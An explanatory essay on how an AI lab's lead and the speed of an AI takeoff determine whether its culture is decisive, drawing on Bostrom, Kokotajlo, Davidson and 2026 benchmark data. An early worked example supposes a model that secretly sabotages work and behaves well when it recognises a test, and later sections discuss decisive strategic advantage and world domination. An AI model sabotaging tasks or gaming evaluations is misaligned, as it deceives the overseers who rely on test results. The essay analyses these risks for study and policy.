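# How lead size and takeoff speed determine whether one AI lab's culture is decisive

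## What are a lead, a takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage, and what do they have to do with lab culture?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field call them labs, though they are businesses that sell products. Their cultures differ, for example in how long they test a system before releasing it and how much weight they give to a researcher's worries when customers are waiting. Whether these differences matter outside the company depends largely on how far the lab is ahead of its competitors and how quickly the technology is improving. The habits of a lab that is alone in the lead may determine how a dangerous new capability enters the world, while those of a lab with four equals may determine little beyond its own conduct.

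Lab culture is the set of shared values and habits that shape what a developer does when no outside rule settles the matter. If the law forbids the release of any model that fails a specified test, the lab's culture has little effect on that decision. But suppose a lab tests a new model for sabotage, meaning whether it would secretly spoil work that people give it, and the model does something odd in a handful of several hundred runs. Half of the evaluation team thinks the test was a bad one, and the other half suspects that the model behaved well in the remaining runs because it recognised the test. A proper follow-up would take six weeks, and no statute or contract determines whether the lab should withhold the model from its own engineers and its customers in the meantime. The decision then depends on whose doubts count in the meeting, and on what happened to the last person who asked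 for a delay.

A written safety policy reduces this room for judgement but doesn't eliminate it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Financial incentives also affect the judgement. An earlier version of the policy required very costly precautions, or even a pause, at the higher thresholds. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, which was among the reasons for the rewrite. Such an incentive has the most influence when a test result is ambiguous, and that is also where a strong culture might resist it.

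### Two ways to measure a lead

A lab's calendar lead is the time a rival needs to reach the lab's present capability. If lab B will take four months to match what lab A has today, A's calendar lead is four months. A's present capability includes models it uses internally but has not released, so product launch dates are only a rough guide to the lead. A leader's advances also spread to its rivals through publications, departing staff, copying and theft. This process is called diffusion, and the more of it there is, the shorter the lead.

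The capability gap, by contrast, is how much more the leader's AI can do at a given moment. Capability has no natural unit, but it can be measured in years of progress at the ordinary pace. Anthropic's policy defines a doubled rate of progress as two ordinary years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold increase in "effective" scale. A year at the doubled rate brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

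Now put a rival six months behind the leader on the same path. At the ordinary pace, six months is worth a factor of three (the square root of nine), and the gap is half a year of progress. At the doubled pace, the same six months is worth a factor of nine, and the gap is a full year of ordinary progress. The calendar lead has not moved at all. (A ninefold increase in effective scale does not make a model nine times as clever. The figures measure distance along the road, not what a lab finds when it gets there.)

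A country's lead is also different from a company's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, puts American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and argues for export controls and other measures that might extend this national lead to between 12 and 24 months. But the leading American company might be only two weeks ahead of another American company, and would then have almost no time to spare even though the country had plenty. A government with a national lead could slow all of its own labs together, but a company acting alone can slow only itself.

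The two kinds of lead affect each other. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs were level or close behind, firms in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to impose safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors at a distance, but the mechanism it describes is believable, and a domestic rival two weeks behind would exert the same pressure.

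Developers are in a close race when any of several could soon overtake the leader. How small the lead must be for a race to count as close depends on what the leader wants to do with the time. For example, a three-month lead is long enough to run a two-week test but too short to finish a two-year research programme.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI that is roughly as good as people at research to AI that is far better. Writers disagree about how to measure its speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), presents two definitions. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher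 Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At its recent growth rate, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double, so people living through even Christiano's slow takeoff would see it grow several times faster than it has recently.

The definitions don't always match. A lab might take its AI from human level to far beyond in a few months while the economy barely changed, because the lab had not released anything. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this case especially worrying, since outsiders would see little of what was going on. For a question about lab culture, elapsed time is the better measure, because the decisions in question happen inside the lab, possibly well before they affect the economy. Bostrom's labels are too coarse, though. "Moderate"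 covers both a four-month takeoff and a four-year one, which are very different situations for a company with a six-month lead. In a race between companies, it makes more sense to call a takeoff fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years or more.

Takeoff might be fast if AI does AI research, because better systems would find better methods, which would produce still better systems. If this loop ran on software improvements alone, without needing more chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Those who expect a gradual takeoff reply that AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, giving the world several years of visible change and some chance to adapt. Others expect progress to slow as new ideas get harder to find and hardware and data run short, so a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from AI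 that is superintelligent. The three groups disagree about whether AI's ability to speed up research will grow faster than the obstacles to further progress.

A fast takeoff might turn a small lead into a very large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes the strongest form of this idea to a "dominance doctrine", according to which any lead, however small, can only grow once AI automates AI research.

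### Decisive strategic advantage

Such a lead might grow into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority, technological or otherwise, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The holder might be a state, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also apply the term to companies in *Against racing to AGI*. They doubt that even the winner of a race to build human-level AI would necessarily get such an advantage.

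A project can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of a chapter-by-chapter reading of Bostrom's book, explains that Bostrom asks first whether a project will attain such an advantage and only then whether the project will use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world. A company too scrupulous or too timid to act on its superiority would still have the advantage. The power to destroy is not enough to give a project this advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, perhaps requiring that nobody can successfully attack the holder. Two nuclear powers, for example, can each ruin the other without either being in charge. The same entry adds that what counts as a decisive advantage depends on the period, since a weapon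 that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now.

Very capable AI does not automatically give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, either. Grace observes that the copies of a system might together outdo the rest of humanity while many different parties controlled them, each for its own ends, and that control of technologies is usually spread out in this way. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* points out that a sudden leap to superhuman ability would be sufficient for such an advantage but not necessary, since a modest edge might be enough in a field where attack is much easier than defence. A fast takeoff is therefore distinct from a decisive strategic advantage, because the first concerns the speed of progress and the second concerns who has power over whom.

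### When culture can matter

Three things must be true before a lab's careful culture can change the outcome for everyone else.

The lab must have discretion, meaning that it can act differently without being overtaken. A lab that would lose its place by pausing for six weeks can pause only once, and afterwards someone else makes the decisions at the front. Slowing capability work to do safety work while rivals catch up is called spending the lead, and a lab's discretion is roughly how much of its lead it has left to spend.

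The decision must also have reach, meaning that the outcome for everyone depends to a serious extent on what this one lab does. A company with a decisive strategic advantage would have extreme reach, because everyone else would be at its mercy. A much smaller advantage can also give a lab reach. If only one lab has a model that can find security holes in most of the world's software, its choice of whom to give the model to has considerable reach until someone else has an equivalent. Discretion and reach often occur together, but a lab could have discretion without reach if it were years ahead in a branch of AI that turned out to endanger nobody. It could then do as it liked, but its choice wouldn't matter much.

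Finally, a lab's culture can be decisive only if the people it shapes make the decision. Grace's summary of Bostrom distinguishes the group that works on a project from the group that controls it, and the second group may be much smaller or outside the lab. The researchers may be conscientious, but a chief executive, a major investor or a government department may make the decision. Later, AI systems might make part of it. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate AI research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that people should then treat that evidence with suspicion. At the handoff, the point where a lab lets AI systems direct further AI development, the human staff's habits matter only to the extent that the staff have already built them into the systems or the rules around them.

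A lab might pass all three tests and its culture still make no difference. Imagine that the leader delays its model, and that the company in second place would have delayed it for just as long had it been in front. The leader's staff behaved well, but the world is where it would have been anyway. What gives the tests their meaning is therefore a comparison with the lab that would otherwise lead. If that lab would have put the model straight to work, the careful leader's culture may be worth a great deal. If it would have been more careful still, the world would have been better off with the leader in second place. (Someone who wants to reform the lab that is already in front needs a further comparison, with the same lab unreformed.)

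Labs sometimes use this comparison to justify not slowing down. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This conclusion is convenient for a company that would rather not pause. That doesn't make it false, but it depends on two factual claims, that the lab's rivals are close and that they are less careful, and a lab is poorly placed to judge the second impartially.

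### One decision, two races

In the earlier example of the lab with the odd test result and the six-week follow-up, we assume that progress continues at a steady, ordinary pace and that the nearest rival would use a similar model without investigating.

In the first case the lab is a year ahead. It holds the model back for six weeks and still leads by about 46 weeks when the follow-up ends. It had discretion, because it could delay without being overtaken. It also had reach, at least for a time, because no other model was as capable. If the odd behaviour was a real sign of sabotage, the delay kept the only dangerous system of its kind out of use. The lab also has most of a year to find a remedy and perhaps persuade others to adopt it. If its own staff made the decision, their culture changed what happened, because the rival would have gone ahead in the same position. The long-run effect is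 less certain. If the rival builds a similar model 46 weeks later and ignores everything the leader learned, the careful lab has only postponed the danger.

In the second case the lab is only two weeks ahead, and it makes the same decision for the same reasons. After two weeks the rival has an equally capable model and starts using it. By the time the follow-up ends, the rival is four weeks ahead, and if its model has the same flaw, people have been exposed to that flaw for a month. The careful lab has delayed the risk by two weeks and lost its lead. It could have run a shorter, worse test that fitted within its lead, or warned the rival, which might not have listened. Its caution still kept one more faulty model out of use, which helps if each additional model adds to the danger, but helps very little if one is enough to cause the harm.

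Both cases have the same scrupulous staff and the same test result, and differ only in the lab's lead over its nearest rival. The conclusion also depends on what we assume about that rival. If it were just as cautious, a two-week lead might be enough, because the rival would also stop to investigate. The example also assumes a steady pace of research, which would not hold during a takeoff. If AI research were running at ten times its ordinary speed, a six-week delay would forgo more than a year of ordinary progress.

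## How does takeoff speed change what a lead is worth?

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared how long a takeoff lasts with how far apart rival technology projects usually are. If the takeoff takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, because rivals are rarely that close together. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, possibly without any of them getting far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible for takeoffs of intermediate length.

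He looked for the usual gap in six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country trailed the first by roughly 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellite launch, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on the intercontinental missile and 60 on missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Grace's summary of the chapter puts the gap at a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

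Six state programmes are a small sample, and they built bombs and rockets, whereas AI labs sell software to the public and hire one another's staff. The gaps between AI labs may therefore be much shorter. But secrecy can hide a long lead. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom expected a minimum gap, because a project that has chosen the worse of two approaches may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. A participant in Grace's reading group objected that a rival with the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the code might be specific to the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse.

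Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still end up very unequal. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts one year and the second project starts six months after the first. Each project's AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore has a superintelligent system three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The lead stays six months throughout, but much more happens in the last six months of a takeoff than in the first six.

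Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. That depends on what the leader could do with three months of superiority. It also depends on the assumption that the rival follows the same schedule six months late, and that nothing that happens at the leading lab brings the rival's schedule forward.

### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

Many people who expected a gradual takeoff thought that no single project could pull far ahead of the others. They expected progress to be continuous and spread over many companies and countries, as it was during industrialisation, with everyone buying, copying or stealing everyone else's improvements. Paul Christiano described this future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that description but argued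 that there was still at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to dominate the world.

Kokotajlo argued that on several occasions in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down aircraft 30 years older than itself until it ran out of ammunition. A state 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have taken over. If progress runs ten times faster, 30 years' worth of it takes three years, and if it runs a hundred times faster, about four months. A lead of four months to three years might then be enough, and Kokotajlo thought leads of about that size were normal in technology.

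The historical step in his argument is weaker than it looks. One of his examples is the Germany of 1939 transported back to 1910, where its tanks would soon have needed more fuel and better steel than Europe could then supply. Similarly, a lab far ahead in software would still depend on other people's chips and electricity.

Kokotajlo then modeled how a project could keep such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, by also using what others publish. In the model, each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish them. Every project can use all the published discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries has more to work with than any rival, so it discovers things slightly faster and its lead grows.

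Leaks and spying would work against this, but Kokotajlo expected them to increase only a little, since the people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from going abroad, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. He also thought that investors or a parent company could support an unprofitable lab for about five years.

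Kokotajlo then imagined the leading companies becoming secretive, with the first a year ahead of the second and leaks cutting its lead to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. At ten to a hundred times the speed of industrial-era progress, though, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to be worth the 30 years the argument requires, progress would have to be at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

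### The retraction

Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has made a hundred discoveries that its rival lacks. If the rival makes ten discoveries a month, the project is ten months ahead. If everyone then starts to innovate ten times faster, the same hundred discoveries put it only one month ahead.

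He imagines two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate up the ramp, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This represents projects that keep all their ideas to themselves. Now suppose that 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The wind represents public research, which supplies nine-tenths of the leader's new discoveries, while the leader makes the rest in-house. The distance between the cars then grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically, because the wind speeds up the second car at the same moment as the first, even though it is further back on the ramp.

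Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought that a 30-year lead would have been enough for a decisive advantage in the industrial era, and that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one. A commenter suggested that such an advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. But it wouldn't support the original argument, because when most progress is shared, the lead in ideas barely grows either, and a project that starts three years ahead ends up with far less than the equivalent of a thirty-year lead.

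Christiano had meanwhile accepted part of the case. In a comment that the review quotes, he agreed that a major world power might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war with ease, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not think the same was true of a company, for reasons he had given in a 2014 guest contribution to Grace's reading group. He argued there that a small group with better technology usually still does less research than everyone else combined, and that it usually sells or leases its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

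That figure depends heavily on the team's size. By the same reasoning, a lab that spent a hundred billion dollars a year would need a hundredfold improvement, which is enormous but no longer absurd for a company whose AI does its research. The comparison also assumes that the company has to outproduce the world. Kokotajlo replied that he was thinking of a company that gained control of a government from within, which might take much less.

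### Three months at ten times the pace

The two ways of measuring a lead fit into one equation:

capability gap = calendar lead × pace of progress

The gap is measured in months of ordinary progress, the lead is measured in calendar months, and the pace is how many times faster than usual the rival will cover that gap. If the pace rises tenfold, the gap must grow, the lead must shrink, or both, and the equation alone doesn't determine which.

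Suppose one lab is three months ahead when progress speeds up to ten times its ordinary rate. If its rival stays three months behind, the capability gap grows from three months of ordinary progress to 30 months. If instead the leader has only a fixed stock of private advances, equal to three months of progress at the old pace, the rival can make the same advances in a tenth of the time, and the calendar lead falls to about nine days.

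Most real cases would lie between these. The table shows where the two labs would stand a year after the speed-up, for different shares of the leader's progress that come from its own private work. It assumes that the leader keeps progressing at ten times the ordinary pace, that everything else it uses is available to both labs, and that the rival's private research is 80% as productive as the leader's, a figure chosen only for illustration.

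| Share of leader's progress made in-house | Capability gap after a year (months of ordinary progress) | Calendar lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 days |
| 10% | 5.4 | 17 days |
| 30% | 10.2 | 33 days |
| All | 27 | 103 days |

In the second row, which corresponds to Kokotajlo's wind, the leader's advantage in capability has nearly doubled while its advantage in time has fallen by about four fifths. An outsider could therefore correctly conclude that the leader was pulling away in capability even though the rival had almost caught up in time.

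### Who gets the acceleration

Which row of the table applies depends on whether the leader produces the acceleration in-house or shares it with its rivals. If a rival speeds up only when it reaches the capability the leader had three months earlier, the acceleration is private and the calendar lead holds. If the rival speeds up on the same day as the leader, despite having a worse AI, the acceleration is shared and the calendar lead shrinks.

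A lab's own AI researchers, running on its own chips and using unpublished methods, produce private acceleration. Published papers, better chips sold to everyone and AI models that anyone can rent produce shared acceleration. A lab partly decides whether the acceleration from its own models is private or shared. If it sells its best coding model to the public, rivals' engineers may be able to use it to build their next model. If it keeps the model for its own staff, it gives up revenue that could have paid for more computing power, and rivals that do sell may eventually outspend it. It can also sell an older model while using the newer one internally, which brings in some revenue without giving rivals its best tool.

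The effect of theft is less clear. Kokotajlo may be right that spies would not become ten times as successful because research had become ten times as fast, which would favour a lab that keeps secrets. But each successful theft would be worth more. A rival that stole a copy of an AI system able to do research would acquire a research workforce as well as a set of ideas, and in the windless case above it would gain two and a half years of ordinary progress in one night. Bostrom noted, however, that a follower too far behind may be unable to use what it learns, because the leader has moved to a platform that the follower lacks. A lab with far fewer chips might be in that position even after stealing the system.

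### Three months for the board

People at a lab have as long to think as their lead lasts in calendar time, so a three-month lead gives a board three months to deliberate at any takeoff speed. If the leader stops all work, a rival three months behind will catch up in three months, whether that takes a quarter of a year of ordinary progress or two and a half years of it. A fast takeoff therefore doesn't by itself take away a lab's discretion. If only the leader speeds up, it has as much time as before, and its decisions affect more because nobody else has anything close to what it has. If rivals speed up too, the lead shrinks to nine days, which is all the time the board has, and a rival will soon face the same decision whatever the board does.

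Even so, a three-month allowance for delay is tighter in a fast takeoff. At ordinary speed, a lab that produces a new generation of models every six months would face perhaps one major decision in that time. At ten times the speed, it would produce a new generation every 18 days, or about five in three months. Two successors would arrive during the six-week investigation of a model's odd behaviour, which seemed reasonable at the ordinary pace, unless the lab held them back too. The lab could still take the six weeks, but they would come out of the same three months as every other delay.

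A faster takeoff also makes mistakes about the rival more serious. Suppose the leader believes it is three months ahead, but its real lead is two and a half. At ordinary speed, it has misjudged the gap by two weeks of progress. At ten times that speed, the same error equals nearly five months of ordinary progress, and a rival it expected to be well behind may already have the capability the leader was being careful about.

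### How a software intelligence explosion might work

The tenfold pace has so far been only an assumption. A software intelligence explosion is the mechanism most likely to produce it privately. Labs already use AI for part of their research, and Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI could do all of it. They hold the stock of chips fixed and count everything else that makes AI better as software, including training methods, data, network design and the tools around the network.

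Better software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds up progress, but the easy improvements are found first, which slows it down. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows in this example even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

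Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, each three quarters as long as the one before. An endless series of them would fit into eight months. (That can't literally happen, since there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but nobody knows how far off it is.)

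The feedback condition is that each doubling must take less than twice as much work as the last one. Eth and Davidson express this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12 and about 8 days. If *r* were 0.7, they would take 41, 55 and 74 days. A takeoff that fails the condition might still be fast for a while. Even with *r* at 0.7, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson put in the same range as the recent yearly improvement from software and hardware together.

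Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in research effort with past improvement in software. The research group Epoch put it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of program ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for solvers of logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards for improvements that these studies left out and arrive at a best guess between 1 and 4. These figures show that an explosion is possible but not that it is likely, because the number of published researchers is a rough measure of effort and chess programs are not much like language models.

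### How large it might be

A feedback loop can satisfy the condition and still fade before it has changed much. Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate how large the change would be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Their estimate starts when a lab replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to go only 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and have to share the same chips. For *r* they take a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They assume that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before reaching its limits.

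They draw many combinations of these values at random and find about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These are years of total progress at the recent rate. Better software and more computing power contributed about equally to that rate, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvement. They also find about a 40% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into four months. They think that fitting thirty years into one would require a major change in how AI works. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's 2025 forecast, part of the scenario *AI 2027*, is more aggressive, and in the model the chance of progress faster than that is only about 20%.

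These estimates can replace the round number in the earlier calculations. If the leader automates its research three months before its rival, and its software then improves at the median rate of eight times the usual, it will have made two years of software progress by the time the rival automates its own research. That is equivalent to one year of overall progress. If three years of progress fit into four months, the pace is nine times the usual, and a rival three months behind would at some point be more than two years behind in capability. A tenfold pace for a whole year, however, belongs to the fastest 20% of cases.

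Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact figures. They partly guessed the inputs, especially how far software is from its limits. They also assume that the leading lab never pauses to understand what its AI has produced, check that it is safe or consider the legal risks, so it uses up none of its lead. A lab that insisted on understanding each new system before using it to build the next would have a slower takeoff than the model predicts, and how much slower would depend partly on its culture.

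### The shortage of chips for experiments

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. People estimate *r* from past improvements, which came while the supply of chips was growing very quickly. If much of that progress came from the extra experiments those chips made possible, then nine hundred times as many researchers with the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

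Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every month. Labs can try ideas on small models and predict the results for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. A large AI workforce could also find the bugs in an experiment before running it, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and turn to research that needs less computing.

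These replies work best if small experiments remain informative. If the important discoveries show up only in models close to the largest a lab can train, greater efficiency will mostly go into improving those models and will hardly increase the number of useful experiments. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem, and add that training a new generation of AI can take months, which would slow the loop unless training runs also became shorter. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate of *r* substantially to allow for fixed hardware, but they still assume in their model that additional labour can always partly make up for scarce computing power. If it can't, the explosion could end quickly. They cite two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that it would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

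Only experience with largely automated research is likely to settle the disagreement. If software alone can sustain the acceleration, a lab with a three-month lead can produce most of it privately and stay three months ahead while the capability gap widens. If the acceleration depends on new chips, the leader will buy them from suppliers that also sell to its rivals, and much of the speed-up will reach them all at about the same time. The leader could then accelerate more than its rivals only by buying a larger share of the chips than anyone else.

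## How large are the leads between AI labs, and how fast is progress accelerating?

The estimated gaps between AI developers in 2026 range from none detectable between Anthropic and OpenAI to about eight months between those two companies and the best Chinese labs. Anthropic's pace of progress seems to have roughly doubled within a year. The estimates of both gaps and pace rely heavily on test scores, which are a poor measure of some of the things that make a lead valuable.

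### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In late 2025 and early 2026, most insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead, especially in coding agents, AI systems that carry out long programming jobs on their own. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Second Thoughts' review of the second quarter of 2026, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had drawn level with Claude Opus 4.7. It called the race too close to call and predicted that the two companies would keep overtaking each other. This was a comparison of products, though, and Anthropic's engineers were already working with Claude Mythos, a stronger model that outsiders could get only for cybersecurity.

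Google's position is harder to judge. In an informal survey cited by Second Thoughts, fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini for coding, although the respondents may have leaned towards Anthropic. In August, TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) also put Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI. In December, however, Pejic argued in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) that the race was between Anthropic and Google, and that OpenAI would struggle to raise enough money to keep up. Pejic ranks companies by their ability to keep paying for better models, and Google owns its chips, its cloud business and a huge number of products to put AI into, so it could well have more resources than its rivals but weaker models. None of these writers estimates the gap in months.

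### How a test score becomes a number of months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models. Most calculations of a lag compare closed models, which stay on their owners' computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, takes the best benchmark score any open-weight model has reached by a given date and finds when a closed model first reached it. If an open-weight model scores 60 in June and a closed model first scored 60 in January, the lag is five months.

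On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a headline measure of overall capability, Dborin found that the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. That date has now passed, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Dborin didn't put much faith in the forecast either, having repeated the calculation for 18 different benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. In coding, the open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other tests they had slipped back a little. (The 18 are not independent. They include the headline index itself and two versions of the same mathematics contest.)

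The lag also depends on how quickly the closed labs were improving on the test. An open model five points behind is one month behind if closed models have been gaining five points a month, but a year behind if their last five points took a year. Scores rise very slowly near a test's maximum, so a trivial difference in score there can translate to a long lag.

This kind of lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. It equals a calendar lead only if the follower covers the remaining distance as quickly as the leader did. If everyone is speeding up, the follower will reach the leader's current position in less time than the lag.

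Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test each era's models on tasks that were hard at the time. They think it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for the whole period, because labs work on each popular test until its scores stop meaning anything. In every era, a closed lab jumped ahead and the others worked out how it had done so. Each generation of open models took half as long as the last to catch up with the first closed model of its era.

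The halving of catch-up time from one era to the next doesn't necessarily mean that open developers are closing the gap. While they catch up with the first model of an era, the closed labs release better ones, so the lag behind the best closed model could stay at five months. Three eras also provide only two halvings, which is weak evidence of a trend.

### China and the United States

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the US and China looks much like the gap between closed and open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that both Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by a roughly constant interval on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Second Thoughts puts the conventional estimate of the Chinese lag at three to six months but estimates that the real lag is closer to eight, because Chinese models do better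 on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, estimated that Chinese models trailed US models in performance by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap narrowed after GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding.

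Converting a percentage like this into a lead requires knowing how quickly scores were rising. If the best American score had been 6% lower eight months earlier, a 6% shortfall would be an eight-month lag, and the Bloomberg Intelligence and Second Thoughts estimates would be consistent.

### What public scores leave out

Public scores don't cover the models that labs haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. When the internal models are included, that argument fails, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

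A lab can look closer to the leader than it is if it has concentrated on what the tests measure. Epoch AI suspects this of models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably made this way, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. But much of AI research is coding, so a lab that was one month behind in coding and a year behind in everything else might still be a serious competitor in a takeoff.

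Scores are also a poor measure of a lab's computing power. According to Epoch AI, AI labs use most of their computing power for experiments, and a public model reflects only the experiments that have already succeeded. Two labs could release equally good models on the same day while one was using ten times as many chips to develop its next model.

### How advances reach rivals

Advances used to spread most easily through publication, but the leading American labs now rarely publish theirs. Chinese labs still publish many papers and models. Epoch AI doubts that this helps followers more than leaders, since a lab with plenty of chips can read the same papers and make better use of them.

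Staff also carry ideas between labs, for example from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral. They also move from smaller labs to richer ones, which pay more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

Even when a lab keeps its methods secret, releasing a product shows rivals what is possible, and sometimes that is all they need to know to build their own. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited information about how it worked. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs had their own reasoning models within months, in some cases using several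 times less computing power.

The launch also lets rivals train on the model's outputs, a practice loosely called distillation. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, so the method works well unless the model being trained is too small. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens (fragments of text), while about four billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. The leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers.

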